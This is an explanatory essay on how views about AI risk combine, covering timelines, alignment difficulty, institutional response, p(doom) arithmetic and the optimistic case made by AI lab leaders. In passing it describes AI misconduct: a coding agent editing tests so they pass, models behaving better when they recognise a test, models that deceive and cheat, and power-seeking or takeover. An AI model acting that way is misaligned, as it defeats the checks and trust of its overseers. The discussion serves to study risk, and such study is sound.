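# AI risk positions that mix optimistic and pessimistic views

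## Which views about AI risk usually go together, and which combinations break the pattern?

AI risk, in its most debated sense, is the possibility that advanced artificial intelligence causes a catastrophe for all of humanity. Estimates of its probability span nearly the full range from 0 to 100%. Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher, has put it at 99.99%, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), while Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, thinks it is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust.

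Such a number depends on a person's answers to narrower questions about when powerful AI will arrive, how hard it is to make safe, and how well governments and companies will handle it. Any of these questions is a *crux* for someone if a different answer would change their overall view. People tend to give either alarming answers to all of them or reassuring answers to all of them, though some give a mix.

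### The basic terms

*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) means AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work people do. A system that could take over the desk work of an accountant, a programmer and a chemist would qualify, but a program that only plays chess would not. Definitions vary. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, reserves the term for AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. The economists Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, prefer the term "transformative AI", meaning AI that does every economically valuable task better than people and so could automate all labour. They consider this a somewhat higher bar than AGI.

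A person's *timelines* are an estimate of when AGI or a comparable system will arrive. Someone who thinks AGI is equally likely to arrive before or after 2035 has a median date of 2035. Growiec and Prettner collect published dates ranging from 2027 to 2047, but the forecasters were not all predicting the same kind of system, so a date means little without a definition of the system it refers to.

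*Alignment difficulty* is how hard it is to build AI that reliably pursues what its developers intend. For example, a company might train a coding agent to make software pass its tests, and the agent might learn to edit the tests instead. Alignment is easy if ordinary further training stops this, even in systems more capable than the people checking them, and hard if the training only makes the agent better at hiding the edits.

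The *institutional response* is what governments, companies and the public do to prevent or contain AI dangers. In 2023 President Biden ordered companies building powerful AI to share safety details with the US government, and President Trump later rescinded the order. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) uses this case to show how elections can undo safety policy. It also describes a success, the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that dealt with the destruction of the ozone layer. Much of the disagreement about institutions is over which of these precedents AI will follow.

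*Overall risk*, often written p(doom), is the probability of an AI-caused catastrophe by some date, whether or not anyone builds powerful AI by then. *Conditional risk* is the probability of catastrophe if someone does build it. Someone who thinks AGI has a 10% chance of arriving by 2040, and a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe if it does, puts conditional risk at 50% and overall risk at 5%. The same person can therefore sound very worried or fairly calm, depending on which figure is quoted.

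### The two standard packages

Daniel Kokotajlo holds the usual combination of alarmed views. He is the lead author of *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research and soon far exceeds human ability. *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, which he wrote with Lifland, Halstead and colleagues in November 2026, forecasts that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. The term refers roughly to the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human team working without AI. The main evidence for the forecast is an estimate by the evaluation group METR that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as it used to. Kokotajlo and his co-authors also think that companies are not on track to align such a system, and they want an industry-wide pause followed by an international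 agreement. Growiec and Prettner list Kokotajlo's overall probability of doom as 70%.

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, is the best-known holder of the reassuring set of views. He and Sayash Kapoor set them out in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and argue that its largest effects will take decades because people and organisations adopt new methods slowly, even when the methods improve fast. They also think people can keep control of AI in the meantime without drastic laws or technical breakthroughs. Narayanan still defended this position eighteen months later in *Intelligence Isn’t Power*, an episode of The Ezra Klein Show.

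Narayanan and Kapoor's position does not depend on alignment being easy. In the joint essay *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Asterisk, 2025), members of both camps agree that alignment is unsolved and that AI systems will stay misaligned on the current path. Narayanan and Kapoor trust other ways of controlling AI, which Kokotajlo and his co-authors expect to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman.

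### Why the answers seem to belong together

Short timelines usually go with pessimism about alignment and control because they leave less time to prepare. If AGI comes next year, researchers have a year to learn how to align it, and a legislature that needs three years to pass a law can't pass one in time. Growiec and Prettner count short timelines, together with the race between companies, among six reasons why alignment is hard. If AI automates AI research, new systems may appear faster than anyone can test the old ones, so expecting AI to improve itself both shortens the timeline and makes control look harder.

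Slow adoption similarly supports the reassuring view, because it postpones the transformation and gives people many chances to intervene along the way. In the joint essay, Narayanan and Kapoor agree that their framework will have failed if people develop and deploy strong AGI (roughly, AI that matches top humans at virtually everything, only faster and cheaper) within the next decade. In an earlier guide in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, they describe each worldview as a "tight bundle" and warn that anyone who mixes the two risks inconsistency.

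The same guide also gives a good reason to doubt that these views are so closely linked. Narayanan and Kapoor write that, beyond a few shared premises, their economic case and their safety case use largely different arguments, and that a reader can coherently accept one without the other. A reader who accepts the economic case and rejects the safety case already holds a mixed position, expecting both slow change and dangerous AI.

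The views common among people alarmed about AI can also be held separately. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, summarizes what many people in AI safety believe in three claims: AI will soon automate AI research, this will quickly produce superintelligence, and superintelligence will transform the world within years. These claims are about the speed and scale of change, so someone can believe all three and still expect the transformation to go well.

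Evidence about how fast AI is advancing does not settle the other questions either. Williams points out that in a 2022 tournament, forecasters with excellent records gave AI a 2.3% chance of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI achieved that score in July 2025. Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario has held up well on the technology, but Narayanan and Kapoor note that its predictions about social effects mostly missed, as Kokotajlo has conceded. His record therefore gives much more reason to take his dates seriously than to adopt his view of how institutions will behave.

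Field found the packages, loosely tied, among 111 AI experts. Those who expected future AIs to be tools without goals of their own also tended to think that people could always switch them off and that others overstate the catastrophic risks. Yet 42% agreed that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about, and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Those shares add up to 119%, so unless many people skipped a question, about a fifth or more agreed with both. Some of them may have had catastrophes from weaker AI in mind. (How often people who give actual probabilities combine them in this way is a separate matter.)

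### A simple formula

The three questions combine by multiplication:

overall risk = P(powerful AI by a date) × P(it is misaligned, given that someone builds it) × P(the response fails, given both)

The three factors are, for short, arrival, misalignment and failure. The example below uses 2040 as the date and round numbers as illustrations. These numbers are not anyone's published estimates, and Narayanan and Kapoor decline to give any probabilities.

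- Alarmed package: 90% × 80% × 80% ≈ 58%
- Reassuring package: 20% × 20% × 10% = 0.4%

The two totals differ by a factor of 144, although no single answer differs by more than a factor of eight, because the disagreements are all in the same direction and multiply. Different answers can also produce the same low total. Someone closer to Narayanan might put misalignment at 80% and the chance that all other controls fail at 2.5%, and would again get 0.4%.

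The failure factor is the chance that the response fails given that misaligned AI has arrived by 2040, so a person's general opinion of governments may be a poor guide to it. Multiplying the factors does not show whether they move together or in what sense they could be independent.

Growiec and Prettner use a longer version. Their p₁ is the chance that transformative AI arrives, p₂ the chance that it then takes over the important decisions, and p₃ the chance that its goals are misaligned. They add p₄, the chance that an AI with good goals at the start cannot correct them when circumstances change:

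p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

Setting all four probabilities at 50% gives a total risk of 19%. Setting arrival at 100%, takeover and misalignment at 30% each, and p₄ at 50% gives 20%. Growiec and Prettner match these two scenarios to the published totals of Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, but they chose the component values themselves. The totals are almost equal, but dividing each by its probability of arrival gives risks conditional on arrival of about 38% and 20%.

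Both formulas leave out disasters involving aligned AI. A terrorist could use an obedient system to design a pathogen, or a small group could use one to seize power. Grey and Segerie treat misuse as separate from misalignment and from "systemic" risks, in which many well-behaved systems together erode human control. Growiec and Prettner acknowledge that the total risk is therefore higher than they calculate.

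### Four mixed positions

A mixed position is a set of answers of which some point towards alarm and others towards reassurance. Four of them come up often.

| Position | Alarming answer | Reassuring answer |
|---|---|---|
| Soon but probably safe | AGI is a few years away | Developers can align it, or the response will be good enough |
| Late but dangerous | AGI would probably end in catastrophe | It is decades away |
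| Hard to align, but institutions cope | Developers cannot reliably align AGI | Governments and companies will hold it back or contain it |
| Solvable but still disastrous | People will not apply the solution, or will do harm with aligned AI | Alignment is technically within reach |

The "solvable but still disastrous" view fits the three-factor formula badly. Misalignment can still be likely even if it is solvable, because a company in a hurry may skip the necessary work. And the formula doesn't cover harm from people who misuse an aligned system.

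A person's overall risk estimate doesn't show which position they hold. Suppose Anna thinks AGI has a 90% chance of arriving by 2040 and puts the risk if it does at 10%. Ben thinks it has an 18% chance of arriving by then and puts the risk if it does at 50%. Both estimates give an overall risk of 9% from AGI arriving by 2040.

- Anna: 90% × 10% = 9%
- Ben: 18% × 50% = 9%

Anna holds the "soon but probably safe" view and Ben the "late but dangerous" one. Their estimates would look similar in a table of p(doom), but would differ widely if the cutoff date were moved to 2100. If Ben thinks AGI is 90% likely by then and his estimate of the risk from AGI, if it arrives, stays the same, his overall risk is 45%, while Anna's cannot exceed 10%.

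### What "doom" means

Published figures are harder to compare than Anna's and Ben's because people use "doom" for different outcomes. Axios lists human extinction, the collapse of civilisation and humanity's loss of control over society. The meaning can change even within one work. Growiec and Prettner first say p(doom) typically means the probability of extinction this century, but then calculate the probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment.

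A person's risk estimate can change several-fold depending on which outcomes they count. Someone who assigns 5% to extinction, another 15% to a lasting loss of control without extinction, and 10% more to some other very bad outcome could honestly report 5%, 20% or 30%. *taboo p doom*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that extinction and disempowerment deserve quite different starting probabilities and may need different measures to prevent them.

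People also disagree about which outcomes are bad. According to *quick polls on agi doom*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, many people who care most about the very long-term future would call it an existential catastrophe if AI took control while human welfare rose rapidly, because humanity would have lost most of its potential for good. Others would be content with that future. Two people who expect the same future could therefore report very different risks.

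Grey and Segerie note that many experts also give no time frame. Sources even report different estimates for the same person. Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of deep learning, appears at 10–20% in Axios and in Grey and Segerie's list, but at about 50% in Growiec and Prettner's. Axios describes Amodei's 10–25% as the chance of "a catastrophic outcome", which is broader than extinction. Comparing that figure with someone else's 10% for extinction alone could make two people who agree about extinction appear to disagree.

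## What would it mean for these views to be independent, and what can a counterexample prove?

The three-factor formula multiplies probabilities for arrival, misalignment and failure, whether or not the three are related. People who call such questions independent can mean at least four things. Two questions are enough to illustrate them: when AGI will arrive, and whether it will cause a catastrophe if it does.

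- *Logical independence*: no answer to one question entails an answer to the other. "Soon" and "late" can each go with "catastrophe" or "no catastrophe" without contradiction.
- *Independence within one person's beliefs*: learning the answer to one question would not change that person's probability for the other.
- *Statistical independence across people*: knowing someone's answer to one question does not help predict their answer to the other.
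- *Causal independence*: the facts themselves do not influence each other. An earlier arrival would not make a catastrophe any more or less likely.

### How the four meanings come apart

In the standard definition from probability theory, two claims A and B are independent for a person if the probability they give A is the same as the probability they give A assuming B. Hedden writes this as P(A | B) = P(A) in *The Rational Partisan*. This is stricter than logical independence. In Hedden's example, favouring government-funded health care doesn't commit someone to favouring government-funded schools, but it gives them some reason to. Similarly, expecting AGI next year doesn't commit anyone to expecting a catastrophe, but they may reasonably think a catastrophe is more likely than if AGI were thirty years away.

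Beliefs can also depend on each other when their subjects are unrelated. If Kokotajlo's dates turn out to be right, someone might start to trust his opinion of governments too. Hedden calls evidence about who holds which beliefs "higher-order", and would set it aside when asking whether two questions are related.

Cruxes can be independent of each other. The forum post *List your AI X-Risk cruxes!* uses "crux" to mean a question whose answer affects a person's estimate of the total risk, whether or not it affects their other answers. Similarly, if a bet pays out only when two coins both land heads, each coin matters a great deal to the bet, but knowing how one landed doesn't help you predict the other.

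Statistical independence across people is the absence of what the political scientist Philip Converse called "constraint". *The nature of belief systems in mass publics* (Converse, 1964) defines constraint as how well an observer could predict a person's other attitudes from one they are known to hold. For instance, an American who opposed expanding Social Security was probably also against nationalising private industries. Constraint is a matter of degree, and Converse thought its sources were more social than psychological, and more psychological than logical. A few people work out a set of ideas, which then spread in "packages" that others come to see as natural wholes, though many of them never learn why the ideas go together.

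Converse called this the static form of constraint and distinguished it from a dynamic form, in which a change in one belief forces a change in another. The dynamic form is about how one person's beliefs change, which can differ completely from the pattern across people. Anna, as before, expects AGI soon and puts the risk if it arrives at 10%, while Ben expects it late and puts the risk at 50%. Suppose each would add five percentage points to that risk on learning that AGI will arrive five years earlier than they thought. Both would then see earlier arrival as more dangerous, but in a group of Annas and Bens, the people who expect AGI sooner are less worried about it.

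Coppock and Green (2020), in *Do Belief Systems Exhibit Dynamic Constraint?*, tested for the opposite mismatch, where opinions correlate across people but do not change together within a person. They gave randomly chosen participants information directly relevant to one political issue but not to a related one, then measured opinions on both. Opinions on the first issue moved, while opinions on the second moved little or not at all, even among participants whose views on one issue strongly predicted their views on the other, including a sample of political elites. The study used convenience samples and issues unrelated to AI, so we cannot infer from it how AI forecasters revise their views, but it does show that a correlation in a survey is weak evidence about whether a respondent who changed their mind on one issue would also change it on another. Brandt and Morgan (2022), in *Between-Person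 Methods Provide Limited Insight About Within-Person Belief Systems*, argue more generally that a survey taken at one moment mixes differences between people with variation within each person, which researchers cannot separate afterwards.

There are good reasons to think that the main AI questions are not causally independent. Heninger (2022), in *Against a General Factor of Doom*, suspected that many people in AI safety first settle on a general level of gloom and then answer every specific question from it. The essay started from a survey of climate experts. Those who expected severe damage and had little faith in current efforts were more opposed to deliberately cooling the planet, though one might expect them to be more interested in alternatives. One reader replied that some answers about AI should go together, since there is less time to prepare if AGI arrives earlier. Policy can also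 affect when AGI arrives, since a government that bans further research postpones it.

Another reader thought that such links explained only part of the pattern. Short timelines are a reason to expect institutions to run out of time, but not to think they would fail to coordinate however much time they had. A generally gloomy outlook and a real causal link between the views would both make pessimistic answers cluster, so we can't tell from a correlation alone which is responsible.

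A package of views can be very common even when the views are uncorrelated, simply because each one is popular. If 80% of a group gives the alarming answer to each of three questions, and their answers are independent, 51% will give all three alarming answers (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). Hedden uses a model of this kind to argue that a cluster can form around the truth. People who think for themselves, and are somewhat more likely than not to get each question right, will give the fully correct set of answers more often than any other particular set. Followers who copy all their answers from a single opinion leader also form clusters, but their answers are correlated even when the subjects are unrelated.

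### What one mixed position refutes

If Anna's position is coherent, AGI could arrive soon without causing a catastrophe, so early arrival does not entail catastrophe. Her position doesn't refute the separate claim that late arrival guarantees safety. To refute that, we need Ben's position, that AGI will arrive late and cause a catastrophe, to be coherent too. Two yes-or-no questions are logically independent only if all four combinations of answers are coherent.

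Anna's case does not settle the other three kinds of independence. She may believe that every year of delay would make AGI safer, which would make her two answers depend on each other. Everyone else who expects AGI soon may expect a catastrophe, in which case timelines would predict risk estimates almost perfectly. Her opinion also has no bearing on whether a rushed project is more dangerous than a slow one.

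Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, draws the same distinction in a footnote about the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "orthogonality thesis", which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with any final goal. Carlsmith, crediting the philosopher David Chalmers, notes that the thesis is compatible with strong correlations in practice between a system's intelligence and its goals, so showing that a combination is possible doesn't show that it is likely.

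Converse's example of a surprising but coherent combination is the Shakers, a religious community that required plain dress, celibacy and withdrawal from the secular world. They prized new technology, and their inventions included a prototype of the washing machine, though a visitor who knew the Amish would have expected them to shun it. The case refutes the idea that withdrawal from the world entails hostility to machines, but hostility might still be a good guess for the next such sect.

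Someone who holds an incoherent position doesn't refute even a claim of entailment. Nobody can consistently want higher government spending, lower revenue and a better budget balance at once, yet Converse reports that Americans who favoured more welfare services also tended to be more insistent on tax cuts. People may never notice such a conflict if they don't think about the beliefs together. Converse describes an experiment in which the psychologist McGuire gave students a long questionnaire with logically related statements scattered through it, without pointing out the connection. When the students answered it again a week later, their answers were significantly more consistent.

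The budget example involves three beliefs, any two of which are compatible. The same thing can happen with AI:

- Companies will deploy AGI by 2030.
- No company will deploy AGI before researchers have solved alignment.
- Researchers will not solve alignment before 2040.

Someone could hold all three views for years without noticing that they conflict, by thinking about timelines on one day and company behaviour on another. Checking their answers in pairs would not reveal the conflict.

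A better test is to describe a future in which all of a person's answers come true. Heninger suggests a demanding version, in which you pick a gloomy or hopeful answer at random to each of nine questions about AI risk, then try to write a plausible future that fits. If every attempt failed for one of the 512 possible combinations, that would be a sign that some of the answers are linked. When people give probabilities, we can also check the arithmetic. Someone who gives AGI an 18% chance of arriving by 2040 cannot consistently give an AGI-caused catastrophe by 2040 a 25% chance, because the catastrophe requires AGI to arrive first. A position that passes these tests is possible but may still be very unlikely.

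### How many exceptions a correlation leaves

Mixed positions would be common even if people's views on AI risk were strongly correlated. We can split a group of people at the median on two questions: how soon they expect AGI and how dangerous they think it would be. Those who expect AGI sooner than most and worry more, or expect it later and worry less, fit the standard pattern. The rest are off-pattern because they expect AGI sooner but worry less, or expect it later but worry more.

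If the two views follow a *bivariate normal distribution*, each has a bell curve and the dots form an oval cloud, densest in the middle. The correlation r measures how closely the cloud hugs a rising diagonal line, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). The off-pattern share is then

off-pattern share = 1/2 − arcsin(r)/π

where arcsin(r) is the angle, in radians, whose sine is r. Meyer (2009), in *The Bivariate Normal Copula*, gives the share of cases below both medians as 1/4 + arcsin(r)/2π, a result the mathematician Stieltjes already knew in 1889. By symmetry the same share lies above both medians, so doubling it and subtracting from 1 gives the formula.

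The angle has a geometric explanation. The two median lines cut the cloud into four regions. Stretching the chart until the oval becomes a circle keeps everyone in the same region, but the lines no longer cross at right angles. In a round cloud, each region's share of the dots is proportional to its angle. At r = 0.5, each off-pattern region narrows from 90° to 60°, a change of 30°, because the sine of 30° is 0.5. Together the two regions span 120° of 360°, so they contain one-third of the group.

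The table also shows the share of people with mixed answers to three questions, if every pair of questions has the same correlation. Someone with mixed answers to three yes-or-no questions has one answer that doesn't fit the other two, so they are off-pattern on exactly two of the three pairs. Adding the three off-pattern shares counts each of these people twice, so the share with mixed answers is half the total.

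| Correlation r | Off-pattern on two questions | Mixed across three questions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 75% |
| 0.25 | 42% | 63% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 50% |
| 0.9 | 14% | 22% |

With three questions and a correlation of 0.5, half the group holds a mixed position. The two standard packages are still by far the most common sets of answers, at 25% each, because the mixed half is spread over six combinations. We should therefore expect to find a handful of prominent exceptions if the packages are real.

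How far an exception departs from the pattern matters more. At r = 0.9, most people who break the pattern are close to the median on both questions, and a small change of opinion would make them fit it. Far fewer than 14% of people are nearly certain both that AGI will arrive within five years and that it will go well.

The formula assumes that the two views are jointly normal, not just normal separately. Raw risk estimates can't be exactly normal because they stop at 0 and 100%, but that alone doesn't invalidate the result, which depends only on people's positions relative to the medians. The formula still holds if stretching each scale makes the two views jointly normal, as long as r is measured on the stretched scales.

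The median split is harder to drop. It makes "soon" and "dangerous" relative to the group, so in a very worried group someone who puts the risk at 30% could count as reassured. Other cut-offs give very different numbers. If only 10% of a group gives the alarming answer to each of two unrelated questions, 18% of the group is off-pattern. That is close to the 14% expected at a correlation of 0.9 with a median split, so the share of exceptions is weak evidence about correlation unless we know the cut-offs.

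### Why multiplying does not require independence

Correlation across people has no bearing on whether one person may multiply their own probabilities. What matters there is whether each probability already takes the earlier steps into account. Imagine 100 equally likely futures in which someone builds AGI. In 50 of them it is misaligned, and in 50 of them the response is too weak to contain a misaligned system. Suppose the two problems tend to occur together, perhaps because a rushed race causes both:

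| | Response too weak | Response strong enough | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Aligned | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

Multiplying the two overall probabilities gives 50% × 50% = 25%, but both problems occur in 40 of the 100 futures. The correct calculation multiplies the chance of misalignment by the chance of a weak response given misalignment, which is 40 out of 50, or 80%. This gives 50% × 80% = 40%. This method works however strongly the two problems are connected, while multiplying the overall probabilities works only if the response is equally likely to be too weak in both rows. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the same point about its own formula, which follows from the multiplication rule and "requires no independence assumption".

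Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne's *AI Survival Stories* calculates p(doom) as the chance that four safeguards all fail. The safeguards are that AI progress hits a scientific barrier, humanity bans dangerous research, AI systems turn out to have goals that spare us, or people can detect and disable any that don't have such goals. If each safeguard has a 50% chance of working given that the earlier ones failed, p(doom) is 6.25%.

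Such conditional chances are hard to estimate honestly. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* gives the example of Nate Silver, who in August 2015 listed six stages Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave Trump at most a 50% chance at each, and so about 2% overall. By late March Trump had passed four of them. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, while prediction markets gave Trump 75%. A candidate who has survived four stages is probably stronger than Silver had assumed, and the estimates for the last two stages should have reflected that from the start.

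Carlsmith's estimate that power-seeking AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070 has six such stages:

65% × 80% × 40% × 65% × 40% × 95% ≈ 5%

Carlsmith warned that people find it hard to imagine having actually learned that the earlier steps came true, and so may treat the steps as less correlated than they are. Arbital quotes the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's advice to give up the method. Carlsmith kept it, arguing that using fewer steps can hide how many things have to go wrong, but also worked out a three-step version as a check. This also gave about 5%, but Carlsmith was used to thinking in six steps by then and doubted that the check did much to remove the bias. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised the overall estimate to more than 10%.

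## How can someone expect powerful AI soon and still think catastrophe unlikely?

The best-known people who seem to hold Anna's position, that AGI will arrive soon and probably go well, run AI companies. They predict that AI will soon outdo people at most kinds of mental work, and they keep building it. Yet they hedge more about dates, and express much more worry about risk, than this might suggest.

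### What the lab leaders have said

Dario Amodei has stated this position most explicitly. In September 2025 he gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" and a 75% chance that they go "really, really well", according to Axios' *Amodei on AI*. His January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* uses "powerful AI" to mean something close to AGI, a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can work alone for indefinite periods and can run as many copies at once. Amodei wrote that it "could be as little as 1–2 years away" but could also be much further off.

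Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported Amodei's view as a "strong belief" that such AI would arrive within a year or two, but the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in a reply called *On The Adolescence of Technology*, points out that Amodei wrote "could" and not "probably will". Amodei's firmer claim was that if progress continues at its past rate, which he called uncertain, AI will be better than people at essentially everything within a few years. Mowshowitz expects powerful AI later than Amodei does, giving it less than a 10% chance of arriving by the end of 2027, but he is more worried about what happens when it arrives.

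Elon Musk has put the risk as high as 20%, and said in April 2024 that AI would probably be smarter than the smartest human within two years. After his company released its Grok 4 model in July 2025, he said that AI would most likely be good, and that if it wasn't, he would at least like to be alive to see it happen.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, told the podcaster Lex Fridman in July 2025 that AGI had about a 50% chance of arriving by 2030. By AGI he means a system with all the cognitive abilities people have. He declined to give a p(doom), because a number would imply precision that nobody has, but called the risk non-zero and probably non-negligible. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025) that the takeoff towards superintelligence had already started, and listed solving the alignment problem as work still to do. Both men expect AI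 soon and sound hopeful, but neither statement estimates the risk as low, so they are weak examples of the position.

### Does a 25% risk count as unlikely?

Amodei's 25% is much lower than Kokotajlo's 70% or Yampolskiy's 99.99%, but high compared with most other risks that people accept. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* compares a 10% risk to Boeing's head of safety announcing before take-off that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. Like Anna, Amodei thinks a good outcome is more likely than a bad one, in his case three times as likely, but her figure for the risk was only 10%.

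His number also covers more than AI escaping human control. The two chances he gave add up to 100%, so if we take them literally, "really, really badly" has to include every bad future. The January essay describes five kinds of danger:

- AI systems that pursue hostile goals of their own
- terrorists or other individuals who use AI to cause mass destruction
- a dictator or company that uses AI to seize power
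- mass unemployment or extreme concentration of wealth
- upheaval from all the other technologies that AI produces

Amodei has not said how the 25% divides among them. If half of it came from the last four, his estimate of the risk from AI pursuing its own goals would be 12.5%. Someone could therefore be fairly optimistic about alignment and still estimate 25% overall.

The figure also averages over very different futures. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. He thinks the risk depends heavily on what developers and governments do, and that the right choices could make it "very small". This can sit alongside a 25% estimate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the risk is 5% if people choose well and 45% if they choose badly, and that each is equally likely:

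50% × 5% + 50% × 45% = 25%

Someone with these beliefs is optimistic about what people could achieve and only moderately optimistic about what they will in fact do.

### The argument from trial and error

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job, and doesn't really argue for it. There is an argument available, though, and its parts appear in Amodei's essays and in the work of people who don't run companies:

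1. Developers can test current models and correct much of the bad behaviour they find.
2. Each model is only somewhat more capable than the one before, so the methods mostly carry over, and the older model can help to test and train the newer one.
3. Dangerous tendencies show up first in models that are too weak to do great harm, which gives developers a warning and something to study.
4. Careful developers at the front of the field improve the odds for everyone, because others copy their methods and because their AI can help defend against badly built AI.

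None of these steps includes a date for AGI. The argument requires the jump from one model to the next to be small compared with what developers learn in between, and that could be true whether AGI takes three years or thirty.

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, AI researchers who did not head companies, made an early version of this case in *AI Is Easy to Control* (November 2023). They pointed out that developers can read and alter every number inside a neural network, while parents and teachers can only influence a child's brain from outside. They also argued that each generation of controllable AI can help control the next, and put the chance of a catastrophic AI takeover at roughly 1%. That figure excludes misuse, so it is not directly comparable with Amodei's. The essay did not address when powerful AI would arrive, and its evidence came from models that did little on their own initiative.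 Developers can also read every number in a network without knowing what the numbers do.

The evidence for the claim about current models has since improved. Evan Hubinger (posting as evhub, 2025), who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* that most current language models are pretty well aligned. Hubinger thought the choice between the values Claude 3 Opus would hold after long reflection and those of a typical human was close, but leaned towards Claude. Hubinger was still very worried about future models, because success with systems that people can check is limited evidence about systems they can't.

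Ajeya Cotra doubts that the tests show even that much. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she notes that when a model does well on an alignment test, it is hard to tell whether training made the model safer or just taught it to pass the test.

#### Mostly aligned AI

Rohan Subramani accepts most of the argument but rejects its conclusion. In *Does most AI x-risk come from mostly-aligned models?*, posted as RohanS (2026), Subramani is about 90% confident that current AIs try to do roughly what their developers and users intend on the vast majority of inputs. If so, Subramani gives an 80% chance that this will stay true up to early superintelligence, which makes the combined probability 72%. Yet Subramani also thinks that misalignment would carry more than a 10% existential risk even if every AI ever built were like this, because of how these AIs would behave on the remaining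 inputs. A system that handles a billion requests a day and goes badly wrong on one in ten million would do so a hundred times a day, and the harm would depend on how much it could do each time.

Owen Cotton-Barratt, replying in the same discussion, accepted Subramani's first two claims but disagreed with the 10%. Cotton-Barratt thinks most of the risk comes from AIs that consistently pursue large unintended goals, not from AIs that rarely do. This reply is about the closest the exchange comes to the trial-and-error case from someone who doesn't run a lab, though Cotton-Barratt gave neither a date nor a total risk. Kokotajlo asked whether the claim about current AIs would also be true of human slaves. The comparison is a problem for the argument because slaves might do what their owners intend almost all the time and still revolt when they get a realistic chance. If AIs are similar, we can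 learn little from their good behaviour during a period when they couldn't have succeeded at anything else.

Joe Carlsmith, who made the six-stage estimate, has since described how the problem might be solved. *Video and transcript of talk on giving AIs safe motivations* (Carlsmith, 2025) outlines a technical solution and stresses that the non-technical parts of the problem are crucial too. Someone can have such a solution in mind and still think developers may well fail to carry it out.

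#### Sudden changes and shared failures

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, turns much of the trial-and-error reasoning into formal claims. One is that its models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. This claim rests partly on experience with earlier Anthropic models, on the idea that lessons carry over from one generation to the next. Anthropic lists as a limitation that capabilities and tendencies may change suddenly with scale, in which case the record of earlier models could be misleading. It also acknowledges that models may recognise tests more often than it thinks, and so could behave better under observation than elsewhere.

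Amodei calls the claim about careful developers the "race to the top". When someone accepts a job at Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to explain why to the companies they turned down. He reports that after a few candidates do this, other companies nearly always become more interested in the practice. He admits that the effect is stronger for a company in the lead, and that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field.

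In January, Amodei himself described a weakness in the hope that good AI will defend against bad AI. AI companies use similar training methods, so a flaw in those methods could affect all their systems at once, including those meant for defense.

Amodei has a separate reason for thinking catastrophe is avoidable. He argues that the theory that AI will almost inevitably seek power wrongly treats AI as fixated on a single narrow goal, while real models are psychologically more complicated. Eliezer Yudkowsky replies that the number of goals is irrelevant, because power and resources are as useful to an AI with a hundred goals as to an AI with one. If he is right, complexity alone doesn't protect us, but training may or may not produce goals that conflict with ours.

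### Can trial and error keep up?

Short timelines seem to undermine the case for optimism. Harlan Stewart, a critic quoted in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, accuses AI companies of predicting superhuman minds within years while suggesting there is enough time for trial and error.

One possible answer is that calendar years are a poor measure of how much safety research can get done. If AI does most of the research, one year may contain as many safety experiments as ten used to. But the same AI also speeds up work on capabilities. If both go ten times faster, developers do as much safety research per generation of models as before, in a tenth of the time. That leaves less time per generation for anything that still runs at human speed, such as investigating an incident or passing a law.

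Amodei (2026) gives a different answer in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He argues that extra time is more useful when researchers have relevant models to study. He thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when studying alignment was like studying human psychology in bacteria. But current models can deceive and cheat in ways that researchers can examine. He now thinks that even one or two extra years before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk if developers used them for alignment.

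So Amodei accepts that less time means more danger. He wrote the September essay because he believed that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly by helping to build the next AI systems, and that this progress could outpace people's ability to control it. His beliefs about timing and risk therefore depend on each other. He remains optimistic because he also believes people can slow AI development down.

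Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the November forecast with Kokotajlo, argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) that a year or two is far too little, and that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The United States is nowhere near that far ahead of China, so Lifland concludes that reducing the risk that much would probably also require an international agreement. Much of the disagreement between Lifland and Amodei is about how long alignment will take, which nobody has a good way to measure.

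#### Did the dangers show up while they were small?

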